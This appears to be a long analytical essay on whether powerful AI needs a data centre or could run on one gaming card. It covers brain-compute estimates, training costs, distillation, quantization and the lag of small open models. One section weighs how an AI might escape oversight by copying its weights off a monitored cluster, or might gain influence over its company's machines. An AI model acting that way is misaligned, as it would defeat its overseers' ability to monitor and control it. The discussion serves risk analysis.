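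Kaplan said that many of the models used "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever worked. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶.

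Reinforcement learning explains some of the gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The first stage has improved too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss figures alone don't show how much of this faster fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

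All this complicates the case for a data-centre start. Christiano expected gains from cleverness to shrink, but they have grown. 1a3orn's verdict on algorithms and computing power also looks less one-sided than it did in 2023. One practical worry, raised by backslashN, is that plans to control AI by monitoring only the largest clusters will miss dangerous models. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, less than a hundredth of Colossus 2's projected size, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months at a typical 40% of peak speed.

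This does not mean that hardware in a basement would be enough. By the same arithmetic, such a run takes about 70 million card-hours, or $140 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. A single RTX 5090 running nonstop at its full 8-bit speed would need more than 3,700 years.

Better algorithms are also expensive to find. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that they account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, but counts computing power for experiments as one of the things that produce them. Researchers without it cannot find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He uses a simple model of the relationship:

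software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

With the same researchers and a hundredth of the computing power, progress would be about eight times slower. The exponents are rough, but they show how most progress can come from better algorithms and still be made mostly by large projects. Colossus 2 at its projected size could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than three days, leaving the rest of the year for experiments and serving users. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

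Hanson's other claim, about small insights, fits the new evidence well. 1a3orn cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A large company can test thousands of such changes and keep the ones that help. Yudkowsky was right that algorithms would matter a great deal, but so far they have come from the kind of organisation Hanson described.

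### What this means for a lone AI

On this view, the first AI that could threaten anyone begins with far more resources than a seed AI would have. It may have thousands of copies of itself, a large budget for experiments and skilled people working to improve it. Anthropic already delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and the trend, "given enough compute", points to an AI that can develop its own successor. Yudkowsky's feedback loop may be starting inside a data centre, with its owner's approval.

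The owner of a data centre can also monitor an AI running there. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports on how well it oversees the actions of its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. Such oversight can fail, but a program in Yudkowsky's basement would have had none unless its programmer was watching.

An AI that copied its weights to another machine would escape most of this oversight and keep what it had learned in training, but it would lose the cluster and, with it, most of its resources. One server with eight H100s has less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing capacity projected for Colossus 2.

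Losing computing power would slow the AI's research especially severely, because it needs hardware to think as well as to run experiments. With a thousandth of the computing power for both, it would make a thousandth of the progress according to Tadepalli's formula. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, but the AI would clearly fall behind the copies it left at the company, which would go on improving.

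More than 60 giant sites hold about 27% of all deployed AI computing power (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), so nearly three-quarters of it is elsewhere. That hardware also has owners, so the AI would have to rent it, steal it or persuade someone to provide it. An AI that wanted more computing power might do better to stay where it was and gain influence over how the company used its machines.

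### Does a large first AI rule out a small one?

Even if the first powerful AI needs a data centre, later ones may run on less hardware, because they do not have to repeat the search that produced the first. Creating DeepSeek-V3 took millions of card-hours, but anyone can now download it and run it on a $10,000 server.

Hanson's successful predictions about sharing further weaken the conclusion. If knowledge and improvements pass easily from one AI to another, a small project can start from what large ones have found. It can use their published methods, download open weights or train on a larger model's output. If AIs were incompatible and improvements to one didn't transfer to others, as Yudkowsky pictured, a small newcomer would have much more to discover.

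The size of current projects is also poor evidence of the least hardware that could run a model of a given ability. A company at the frontier buys more hardware as long as the improvement is worth more than it costs, so its spending mainly reflects how much people will pay for the best model available. The minimum may fall a long way as methods improve.

Showing that no powerful AI can be small would also require the premise that, however good the methods become, the necessary knowledge will take up a great deal of memory or using it will take a great deal of computation. Hanson's phrase "vast mental content" suggests the need for memory, but he never estimated how many bytes that content would fill. Yudkowsky didn't estimate the minimum number of bytes needed either.

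Sharing also puts a small AI at a disadvantage, because its larger competitors have the same knowledge and more hardware to use it on. Hanson's view therefore allows for a powerful AI on a cheap machine, if it comes later and has larger rivals at least as capable. The view would be wrong if a small AI came first, or if it overtook the large ones without acquiring comparable resources.

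## The case that human-level AI will still fit on one graphics card

Steven Byrnes thinks a powerful AI on a cheap machine could come first, whereas Hanson expects it to come late and face larger rivals. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that a small group will discover a new kind of AI that needs far less computation than a language model, and that within two years it will go from seeming irrelevant to outthinking people in almost every field. He calls it brain-like AGI because he expects it to learn by methods like those of the human brain rather than by imitating text. He guesses that one gaming card could run such an AI at human speed, and could also train it.

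Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and treat language models as a continuous path to superintelligence. His view is closer to Yudkowsky's, except that he doesn't think the jump requires an AI to improve itself. He thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already be about as good at everything else, so the critical part of the jump would be over.

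### A learning method that fits in the genome

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it starts out more or less random and learns skills from vision to language. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and it has to fit the instructions for building the cortex as well as the rest of the body. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design worked out farming, science and spaceflight, which had no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

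He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning method that a small team could program if they understood it. Nobody understands it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and their simulations of these theories are toy models.

The genome is good evidence that the program can be short, but a short program may still need a cluster, as the code for language models does. Byrnes bases his claim about hardware on a separate estimate of how much the brain computes.

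Byrnes argues that language models lack this core because almost all their power comes from imitation. A model trained on examples of people saying something in a certain context learns to say it in that context, whereas a person who hears something puzzling may say "huh?" and try to work out what it means. Byrnes also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having a grammatical language to copy. He argues that a model trained on text with no grammar would not invent one. In his view, imitation makes models useful quickly but naturally limits them to existing human knowledge.

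A brain-like AI would have to build up its abilities without that shortcut. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it well past that level took little more. He therefore expects most of the research to come before the new AI does anything impressive. He guesses that going from that point to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the brain's remaining tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

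### How much arithmetic does a brain do?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes asks what it would take to run an AI that can do science as well as John von Neumann. He assumes people have known how to build one for about three years and have spent that time making it more efficient, so his question is not about the first such AI. He takes the brain's computation as an upper limit on what the AI would need.

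The method comes from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by how often a spike passes through each one, and by the arithmetic needed to do the same job, gives the computer's required speed:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second through each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better synapse count, because the higher count doesn't account for the many neurons that have fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 1 FLOP per spike, matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

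The choice of 1 FLOP matters most, since Carlsmith's range for it covers a factor of 100. Byrnes cites work suggesting that the synapses on a cortical neuron do little more than combine signals with ANDs and ORs. He also compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes orders of magnitude longer than multiplying them directly. Programming the brain's learning method directly should likewise take much less computation than simulating neurons. He would divide the estimate by about 100 to account for this, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number.

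In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer struggled to make a perfect imitation of it run on a 3 GHz PC, which had a clock speed a thousand times faster. Less faithful imitations had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

The people who wrote those low-compute imitations knew which details of the console the games needed, but nobody knows which details of the brain intelligence needs. Byrnes's own list of doubts starts with the possibility that researchers will miss an important principle and make up for it with more hardware. Carlsmith's upper figure would require about 1,200 RTX 4090s. In 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was higher still, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even though those forecasts were for an AI much less capable than von Neumann.

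### Ten gigabytes or a hundred?

Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information. He reckoned that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 GB and contained about 100 times as much knowledge as any one person has about things like vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. One person's knowledge of these things would then fit in 1 GB. This kind of knowledge takes up perhaps a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB. As a check, he calculated that accumulating 10 GB over 25 years would mean storing 100 bits every second, a rate he thought was, if anything, too high.

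It is also very little for 100 trillion synapses, about a thousandth of a bit each. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In vision, for example, each patch of cortex has to learn separately to detect edges in its own part of the scene, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. He has no equally tidy explanation for most of the rest of the cortex.

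This affects speed as well as storage. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 1,000 GB a second from its memory, so it could read 10 GB a hundred times a second, and Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. But to reach its full 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the card has to do about 80 operations with each byte it fetches. That is easy with an edge detector, but if other knowledge isn't reused in the same way, the card will be idle most of the time while it waits for memory, as it is when it runs a language model for one user.

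In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10 GB figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might come to 3 GB, and Peek could also memorise phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes was now comfortable only with a limit of 100 GB. The RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, and the newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

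He still kept his two headline probabilities. He gives 75% to the claim that a gaming PC from January 2023 with an RTX 4090 is enough for human-level AI at human speed, and 85% to the claim that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough for at least a fifth of human speed. He wrote that he had already allowed plenty of room for error, but he hadn't allowed enough for memory. His first estimate of the memory needed was less than half of what the card can hold, and the correction made that estimate ten times larger.

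The original post offers a better defence. Byrnes imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking whether it reminds him of anything. Bob can't think of anything until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the likeness at once. If Bob's brain went through everything it knew with each thought, he would not have needed the hint. Most of a person's knowledge is apparently dormant most of the time. An AI that worked this way could keep most of its 100 GB in the PC's ordinary memory and fetch a little at a time, much as DeepSeek-V3 can run on a server with one consumer card. So a single gaming PC with more memory than most might still be enough, but the card alone could not hold everything.

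In another correction, Byrnes said he had overlooked the difference between what a brain knows and how much it has room to store. A good learner may need to keep track of an enormous number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up, and that takes far more space than the beliefs it ends up with. Byrnes expects a real AGI to keep learning as it works, so it would still need this space after training. He guesses that the unlikely hypotheses matter for less than 1% of the brain's activity, and that an AI could handle the other 99% with a much smaller store. If he is wrong, the memory requirement could be far above 100 GB.

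### Could one card also train it?

Raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this ratio with the one for AI, which Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated at several hundred million. If brain-like AGI has the brain's ratio, an AI that needs little computing power to run will also need relatively little to create.

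Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for that long takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Byrnes cites for GPT-4. An RTX 4090 would still need around 24 years to do that much computation. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps two weeks, which would require more than 600 of these cards. The card can run at up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers at low precision. If the new learning method suited that kind of arithmetic, one card could finish in about two years.

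In a footnote in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes assumes that an AI would learn at least 100 times faster than a person because chips are faster than neurons, many copies could gather experience in parallel, and people are inefficient learners for this purpose. He concedes that training might take many months on a single gaming card, but he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s.

Running copies in parallel saves time only with more hardware, because the total computation stays the same. To finish in nine months on one RTX 4090 at its ordinary speed, the method would have to use about thirty times less computation than a human upbringing. That is possible, since Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative limit, but it is an additional assumption. Ten H100s at full 16-bit speed can do about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in two weeks, a fifth of the computation in a human upbringing.

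Training would be cheap even without such savings. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $2 per card-hour, 6 × 10²² FLOP would cost around $90,000. One commenter on the essay assumed five times as much computation for a human lifetime and estimated roughly $200,000. The claim about training on one card is doubtful, but if Byrnes is right about the brain, a university group could afford to train a human-level AI.

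### Does a compact memory make an AI slow?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and graphics-card programming, accepts Byrnes's figure of about 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second but disagrees about what a graphics card needs to match it. Each neuron connects to only a small share of the neurons around it. Graphics cards get their speed from multiplying full tables of numbers, so they would spend most of their operations on zeros. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that the brain's 10¹⁴ operations are equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ on such hardware, and that the brain has a capacity of about 10 terabytes.

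He reaches a similar conclusion from memory speed. If the card must fetch about one byte for every spike, matching the brain's activity would take 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 delivers 10¹², so it would take a hundred of them.

Byrnes would reply that the brain's knowledge fits in far fewer bytes. Cannell agrees that it may, but argues that compact storage is slow to use. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its weights to work out a single point. A large lookup table takes up much more space but finds the point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain resembles the table, and that its knowledge would take more computation to use if it were compressed.

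Byrnes tested the idea that the brain's extra synapses save computation by comparing the brain with GPT-3, which stores knowledge compactly and uses all its weights for every token. If the idea is right, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He assumed that one forward and backward pass of GPT-3 is roughly comparable to 0.3 seconds of thought in the language-related tenth of the cortex. GPT-3 then needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the cortex 3 × 10¹², so by this estimate the brain gets ten times less thinking out of each FLOP. Cannell redid the calculation and found the two about equal, given the uncertainties. He added that GPT-3 had needed at least a hundred times as much language to learn from. In his view, the brain works like a much larger model that has learned from much less data.

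Byrnes doubts that size explains the difference, but neither he nor Cannell could settle the question. The language models that now fit on a gaming card support Byrnes on one point, since they hold a great deal of knowledge and skill in less than 20 GB and run quickly. But developers trained them on vast amounts of text, and Cannell's argument is about learning from little data, which Byrnes's AI must do well.

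The estimates can be converted into RTX 4090s by dividing by the card's speed and its 24 GB of memory:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cards for speed | Memory | Cards for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | Up to 10¹⁴ | About 1 | Up to 10 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | Up to 10¹⁴ | About 1 | Up to 100 GB | Up to 5 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 1 to 1,200 | – | – |
| Cannell | 10¹⁶ | 120 | 10 TB | About 420 |
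| Metaculus, 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 | – | – |

Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's criticism of a draft. A few hundred cards would be too many to run in a basement, but a tiny fraction of what a frontier company owns.

### Would the first version be a small one?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that before anyone has the complete method, people will have a worse version, and they can make up for its faults by running it on a large cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger machine to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would make the transition smoother.

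Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. By his estimate, going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play in Go took 30 to 300 times more computation, and chess and Go programs in general took years to pass through the human range. He gives about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s will take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

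Byrnes answers that his claim covers the period starting when the new AI first does something impressive that language models cannot. Before then, it would be one obscure research topic among many, and nobody would pay to run it on a huge cluster. He also doubts that mixing in imitation would help, comparing it to a device in Alice's head that made her repeat whatever Bob said, which would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from imitation and an AI could use far more of it than they can.

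Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's learning method may combine twenty or so innovations. A researcher who had found half of them should then have a weaker AI. Someone else pointed out that an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in place. That is a fair point about copying, but researchers who understood what each piece did could probably build a cruder engine sooner, as the inventors of steam engines did.

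Greenblatt has the better argument about who would reach human-level AI first. Large clusters already exist, and a method that works on ten H100s would probably work better on 10,000. Byrnes's best counterargument is that people do far more experimenting on small machines than on giant ones. A startup or university group might find the method and push it to human level on the hardware it had, without stopping to make it run on a cluster. That could happen, but only if the group got most of the way to human level before a larger one noticed.

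Greenblatt's objection is consistent with human-level AI eventually running on cheap hardware, because he describes AI algorithms improving gradually from perhaps a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to the same level. Byrnes expects that period of improvement to be short, because he thinks the long series of improvements in language models came from their dependence on data and computation.

### Why has nobody found it?

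Christiano argues that if a far better method existed, companies spending billions on AI should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but he lists a few ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the confusion about how to infer causes from data, which lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. His main example is the cortex, which uses a learning method that works but that nobody has managed to explain.

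Cannell doubts that the cortex contains any such surprise. He argues that evolution arrived at similar solutions in several distant lineages, and that AI researchers have now rediscovered them as neural networks. He also cites studies that found similar patterns of activity in language models and the brain's language areas. Byrnes thinks such similarities prove little, since two different learning methods often learn the same features from the same data.

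Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize, but he thought the proof might turn out to be elegant. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check.

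The example still shows that an answer can go undiscovered for 167 years. But a language model helped find it, and Byrnes had argued that language models would not get far beyond what people already know.

### Are language models stuck near human knowledge?

A proof of an open problem is new knowledge, and the Riemann hypothesis was not the only case. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes AI's solution to another million-dollar problem, about the equations of fluid flow. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says Claude's work showed that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it. The claim that AI cannot go beyond existing human knowledge is therefore wrong if taken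 literally. Byrnes's forecast that language models would remain mundane research tools, comparable to Google or a programming library, now looks wrong too.

A weaker version of his view is harder to rule out, because people contributed to these results in ways that are difficult to measure. One of Claude's earlier attempts at the Riemann hypothesis began when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude improved a related bound but did not prove the hypothesis. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, cites this case as one of many discoveries that followed a generic prompt, but adds that such prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and checking its answers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math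 and science research into days* (2026) also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Some people have responded by raising the standard. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who argued, less than a week after the proof became known, that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Byrnes had at least set one of his tests in advance, when he wrote in 2025 that existing AIs were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

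Mathematics is also unusually well suited to language models. A computer can check a proof, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, whereas a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. The results of 2026 therefore don't prove that language models can do everything a person can. But they are strong evidence against Byrnes's reason for thinking they can't, since models trained mainly by imitation went beyond the people they imitated. Two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, Byrnes repeated in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that the cortex's learning method is "different from and more powerful than LLMs".

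This dispute affects Byrnes's prediction about who will build the first superintelligence, but not the estimate for one graphics card, because the brain needs the same amount of computation whether or not language models have a ceiling. If language models can lead to superintelligence on their own, the first one will probably start in a data centre. If they can do original research, they might also find the brain-like method themselves, and the companies running the most copies would have the best chance. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, and he isn't sure it matters, because he worries about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

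### How soon could a new method arrive?

Some people who think AGI requires a new paradigm conclude that it must be far away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against them in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years before he wrote, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. For one as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it is sixteen. One way to write the rule is:

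chance of an advance within the next r years = r ÷ (t + r)

Here t is the number of years since the last one. With t = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years, and with t = 16, after a little over five. These numbers are very rough because each rests on a single interval, but they overlap with Byrnes's own 2025 guess of 5 to 25 years.

Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. They have the hardware now, so he argues that a company that believed in a new method could quickly train models the size of a human brain with it. This supports Greenblatt's view that the first powerful version will be large.

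However, Alexander also expects the leading companies to avoid betting on new paradigms while language models keep improving. That would leave new paradigms to small groups for some years, and on Byrnes's figures they could afford the hardware. A small group could then be first if its method reached human level before the results persuaded a large company to copy it.

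## The case that large models come first and small copies follow

A position between Hanson's and Byrnes's requires no new kind of AI. A large company first creates a capability on a cluster, at great expense. Then that company or another fits most of the capability into a much smaller model, and within months anyone with a gaming PC can run it. On this view, a powerful AI could not start on minimal hardware but could soon run on it. The research group Epoch AI warns in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any capability that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

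How much this matters depends on what a model keeps when developers shrink it, which they do mainly by distillation, quantization and pruning.

### Distillation

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She poured the coffee into the thermos". When the model predicts the last word, ordinary training treats "thermos" as the right answer and every other word as equally wrong, although "cup" was more likely and "giraffe" was absurd. The model has to see many similar sentences before it learns how likely each word is.

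Distillation uses a finished model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. The teacher reads the same passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps 60% for "cup", 3% for "thermos" and almost nothing for "giraffe". The student makes its own prediction, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The program tries to reduce this quantity, summed over the whole vocabulary:

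loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with p equal to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. With a teacher, the student learns more from each passage because the teacher has already worked out the probabilities from trillions of tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations for why this works, such as the information in the relative probabilities of wrong answers, but notes that researchers have not agreed on one.

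A simpler version needs only the teacher's text. The developer has the teacher answer many questions, then trains the student on the answers in the ordinary way. This works even if the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret and only sells access to the model. It suits reasoning particularly well, because a model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes out its working at length, including the false starts and checks that people usually leave out of published solutions.

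Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, measured when distillation, or training a student model to follow a teacher model's predictions, is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, beyond which the students could no longer follow the teacher's predictions and performed worse. With enough text and computation, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

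So it isn't worth training a large model just to make one small one. But companies train large models anyway, to sell access to them, and a small project can use one as a teacher without paying to train it.

### Quantization and pruning

A typical method for quantizing a model to 4 bits divides the weights into small blocks, records one scaling factor per block and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. logdew's *Qwen 3.5 Medium Series* reports that a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits, 30 GB at 8 and 17 GB at 4. The smaller model also runs faster because there are fewer bytes to fetch.

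Quantization introduces a small error in every weight. At 4 bits these errors seem to do little harm, since VentureBeat reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models stay highly accurate. Developers can use fewer bits, but Epoch AI notes that more extreme quantization tends to reduce output quality significantly.

Pruning removes parts of the model. A developer runs sample text through it, estimates how much each part contributes, deletes the least useful parts and trains the rest to repair the damage. Deleting scattered single weights does the least harm but saves little time on a graphics card, which is built to multiply full tables of numbers. Deleting whole layers saves both time and memory but harms the model more. Nvidia made its Minitron models by combining pruning with distillation, using the original model as the teacher for the pruned version.

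Quantization takes the least compute of these methods because it usually needs no further training, but it can't shrink a 16-bit model much more than fourfold without hurting quality. Getting from hundreds of billions of weights to 30 billion requires either distilling the large model or training a small one on a great deal of text.

### A worked example

Epoch AI has collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

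| Model | Date | Weights | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62 |
| s1.1-32B | February 2025 | 33 billion | 63.6 |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 33 billion | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61 |

DeepSeek further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on text that R1 had written. The model stayed the same size but scored 15 points higher than Alibaba's own chat version. Some of that gain comes from reasoning at length before answering, which a model can also learn without a larger teacher. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, scored 59.

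The s1.1 model shows that a teacher model may need to provide very little training data. University researchers made s1.1 by training the same Qwen model on R1's worked answers to 1,000 questions. A thousand answers can't contain much science, so the training must mainly have improved how the model used what it had already learned.

The 8-billion-weight model scored almost twice as high as GPT-4 with about 1/220 of the weights. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up less than 5 GB, while GPT-4 would take up nearly a terabyte. The size comparisons assume that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, an outside estimate that OpenAI has never confirmed. GPT-4 was barely better than guessing on this test, and it dates from before companies trained models to reason at length. So 8 billion weights are enough for this test, but the result doesn't show that the small model can do everything GPT-4 could.

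### How far behind is one gaming card?

Epoch AI used these scores to estimate how long it takes for frontier performance to reach a single gaming card. It included models with up to 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090, with each weight stored in 4 bits. For each test, it drew one trend line through the best scores of these models and another through the best scores of any model, then measured the average gap between the lines in months.

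In a finding dated August 15, 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6.3 months on an index of several tests compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, 7.3 months on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, for example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model, beat the June 2023 GPT-4 by 56 to 31 on GPQA Diamond. But people preferred GPT-4's answers on LM Arena, where it scored 1,275 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 1,169. Still, small models were also improving faster than the frontier there, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

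The lag does not seem to have grown in 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GPT-5 was then eight months old. In August, the successor model, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 on a revised version of that index. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) notes that this was only one point below two much larger open models, with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the first closed model to reach 51 was GPT-5.4 in early March, which puts Qwen3.8 27B about five months behind.

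That is only slightly longer than the lag for open models of any size. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's capability index. The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months in October, for an open model far too large to run on a gaming card.

These lags all measure how long ago a closed model reached the same score, and closed models now improve a lot in a few months. When Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, the best closed models were already at 60 or above. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* adds 6 to 12 months to the lag, because matching an older model in real use takes that much longer than matching it on benchmarks. If that is right, a model running on a gaming card in August 2026 was closer to a year or a year and a half behind.

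### The best models for one card, and what the card costs

By November, Nanbeige4.3-33B, from the Chinese company Nanbeige, had narrowly overtaken Qwen3.8 27B. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives them 306 and 303 on its Progress Index, a combined estimate of general capability. The company's *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, on the same date and scale, gives 341 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and 318 to Alibaba's own 2.4-trillion-weight version of Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8 27B was therefore only 15 points below a version nearly ninety times its size. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the two best small models in April, scored 254.

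By early December, two newer models had moved into first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. One is Qwen4 35B, a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion weights per token. The other is Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer from the American company Thinking Machines. A looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times, so it does more computation with each stored weight, which is useful when memory is scarce.

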